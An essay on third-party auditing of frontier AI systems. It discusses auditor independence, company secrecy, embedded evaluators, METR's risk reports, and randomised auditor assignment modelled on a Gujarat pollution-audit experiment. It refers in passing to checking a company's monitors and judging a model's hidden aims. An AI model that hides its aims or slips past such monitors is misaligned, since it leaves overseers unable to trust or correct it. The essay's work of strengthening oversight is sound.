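Few people know how to audit the most advanced AI systems, and many of those people work for the companies that need auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests accrediting auditors and letting small organisations combine their skills. But training more auditors won't help if nobody knows how to measure the risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't make standard claims about loss of control and researchers have no settled way to test such claims. She wants companies to publish more evidence so that researchers can develop better methods. Her objection applies mainly to an auditor's overall verdict that a model is safe. Auditors can already check simpler facts, such as whether a company tested the version it released or whether its monitors cover every internal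 use.

Every extra person with access to a company's secrets could leak them. Companies accept this risk when they hire financial auditors, or security testers to attack their networks. Six evaluators working on company computers add little risk if many more employees can already see the same material. The risk would be greater if every government and customer demanded its own audit, so they have good reason to accept a shared one.

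An audit that begins when a model is finished will delay its release or have to be rushed. Embedded evaluators can avoid much of this delay by examining training and safeguards while the company is still developing them, much as the FAA gets involved early in an aircraft's development. Checks are also meant to cause some delay, because if evaluators find a serious fault a week before release, the company needs time to fix it.

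Evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to solve. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through. Working without pay, as METR did on Mythos 5.1, removes one conflict of interest, but the evaluator still needs permission to return. Voluntary reviewers can still change what companies do. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version.

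A legal requirement would stop companies from refusing audits, but they might still choose lenient auditors. An experiment on industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly selected some factories for a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

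AI audits are harder to check than pollution readings, because nobody can check a judgement about a model's hidden aims by measuring again with a better instrument. But AI developers could still pay into a similar fund, and a public body could assign the auditors and have a second team repeat part of their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends creating a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. It recommends waiting periods for people moving between auditing and the AI industry as well.
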